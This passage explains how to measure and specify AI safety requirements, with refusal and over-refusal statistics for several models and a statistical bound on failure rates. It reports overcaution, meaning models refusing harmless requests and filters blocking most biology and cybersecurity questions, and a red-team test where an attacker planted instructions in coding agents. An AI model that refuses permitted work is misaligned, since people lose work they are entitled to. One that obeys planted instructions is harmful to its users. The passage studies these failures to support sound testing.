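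Even a ban on one letter can be hard to score. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) sorted 5,267 cases in which 15 models failed to write without a given letter. Of GPT-5.5's 58 failures, 50 were refusals in which the model used the letter while explaining that the task was impossible, and the other eight were real attempts. Of Claude 4.7 Opus's 146 failures, 72 were real attempts, and in another 46 the model broke the rule by restating it. These are counts, not failure rates, but they show that a simple checker can confuse refusal with disobedience, and in a safety test the two need different remedies.

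Tests have to measure both whether a model refuses harmful requests and whether it helps with permitted ones. In September 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Mythos 5.1 and three other models working as coding agents. Each model received 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, and 61 permitted ones, such as testing a website for weaknesses. Anthropic ran every request ten times, with the standard instructions for its coding tool but without the extra safeguards it may use in its products.

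| Claude model | Permitted requests carried out | Malicious requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 99.7% | 83.6% |
| Mythos 5 | 99.0% | 90.7% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 98.4% | 90.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 90.7% |

A model can carry out more permitted requests without refusing fewer malicious ones. Mythos 5 refused as many malicious requests as Sonnet 5 and carried out more of the permitted ones. Opus 5's results do suggest a trade-off, since it was the most helpful with permitted requests and the least likely to refuse malicious ones. Results also depend on the setting. When the models operated a computer, Opus 5 refused 93.75% of malicious tasks and Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71%.

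Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found an even weaker link across 21 open-weight models, mostly older ones. They measured how often each model refused harmless requests that looked risky and how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. The correlation between the two rates was −0.03.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
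| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata refused two-fifths of the harmless requests but still answered more than a tenth of the harmful ones unsafely, so frequent refusals don't prove that a model is safe. Some refusals seem to be reactions to a topic. When a message expressed pride in being Jewish, Llama-3-8B replied that it couldn't provide a response that might seem discriminatory. Language models scored the responses, and Hasan and Biswas report that the two judges disagreed much more about unsafe answers than about refusals of harmless requests.

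Despite the lack of correlation between models, making one model's existing filter stricter will usually block more harmless requests along with the harmful ones. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that the company set Fable 5's filters conservatively so that it could release the model quickly. The filters sent some requests to an older model and triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

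That average hid a large effect on some users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says that one outside group testing Fable 5 reported refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions, and another on about 35% of its tasks. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 but still barred dual-use work in areas such as virology. The 85% figure doesn't show whether more harmful requests now get through.

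### Why testing can't establish "never"

Suppose a model passes every test. Let p be its true failure rate, and let n be the number of independent tests. The chance that all n tests are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians often set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

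p ≈ 3/n.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. A model that failed at that rate would fail 30,000 times in 100 million exchanges. To lower the bound to one expected failure in 100 million exchanges, the developers would need about 300 million tests without a failure.

The bound applies only to the kind of exchange that the developers tested. If all 10,000 tests were about self-harm, and one in a thousand real exchanges is about self-harm, then 100 million exchanges include 100,000 of that kind. The bound allows 30 failures among them, far fewer than the 30,000 it would allow if it applied to all 100 million, but each failure could lead to a death.

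The tests must also be independent. Anthropic ran 61 malicious coding requests ten times each, which gave 610 results per model. If a model had refused every time, the formula with n = 610 would give a bound of about 0.5%. But the ten runs of one request are likely to turn out alike, and treating each request as a single test gives a bound of about 5%.

Real use also differs from the tests, especially when someone is trying to cause a failure. An attacker keeps changing requests until one works, rather than picking them at random. In one test in Anthropic's September report, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios to make Fable 5.1 follow planted instructions.

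| Protection | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Without detectors for planted instructions | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| With the detectors | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |

The detectors stopped most of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 18 scenarios. Anthropic notes that the test favored the attacker, who had trained on the same scenarios, while real attackers seldom know their target so well and risk detection with each attempt. Even so, a success rate per attempt can make a prohibition look much stronger than it is against someone who keeps trying.

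A data-flow rule avoids this problem because the software applies it to every email, including those nobody thought to test. The rule's assumptions still need testing. For example, a team could give the calendar tool 10,000 varied events and check their labels, but even if the team found no errors, the upper bound on the rate of wrong labels would still be 3 in 10,000.

### Recording conflicts with positive requirements

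The calendar agent must notify people promptly and keep private details out of its notices. These requirements conflict when the agent can't determine whether part of a notice is private and the user is asleep. If the agent waits for the user's answer, Bob may make a wasted trip, and if it sends the full notice, he may learn something private. Unless the team decides in advance what should happen, the outcome will depend on which rule the code checks first.

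Alexander's "conflicts with" arrow would show that the two requirements clash, but not how to resolve the clash. A fuller record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Keep private details out of notices; notify attendees within five minutes |
| When they conflict | Part of a notice has the label "unsure" and the user hasn't answered |
| Decision | Send only the meeting's title, old time and new time, and hold back the rest |
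| Reason | Bob can receive an explanation later, but he can't forget a diagnosis |
| Cost | Attendees may not know why the meeting moved |
| Responsible person | The product manager, with the date of the decision |
| Test | Leave a question to the user unanswered and read the notice that goes out |
| Review | When the agent gets a new tool or the notices change |

The entry for the rule's drawbacks is easy to leave out, but it helps whoever later receives complaints about unexplained changes. Without it, a developer might try to improve the notices by adding reasons, which would bring back the leak.

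The chat assistant must avoid encouraging self-harm but still help people who ask about it, and no single decision settles that conflict. A parent might need to know the warning signs, and a refusal could leave a child in danger. The record should therefore limit how often the assistant gives harmful answers and how often it refuses harmless requests, and require the team to measure both rates whenever it changes the model, the prompt or a filter. If the team tracked only harmful answers, it could meet its target by making the assistant refuse to discuss self-harm at all.

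The EU's regulation contains such a record for the nudification ban. Its introductory text states that the ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, and names the rights that justify the interference. It also lists the limits that keep the interference narrow, including the exceptions for consent and for unrealistic images. A provider whose filter also blocks medical illustrations can see from this text that the ban doesn't require blocking them.
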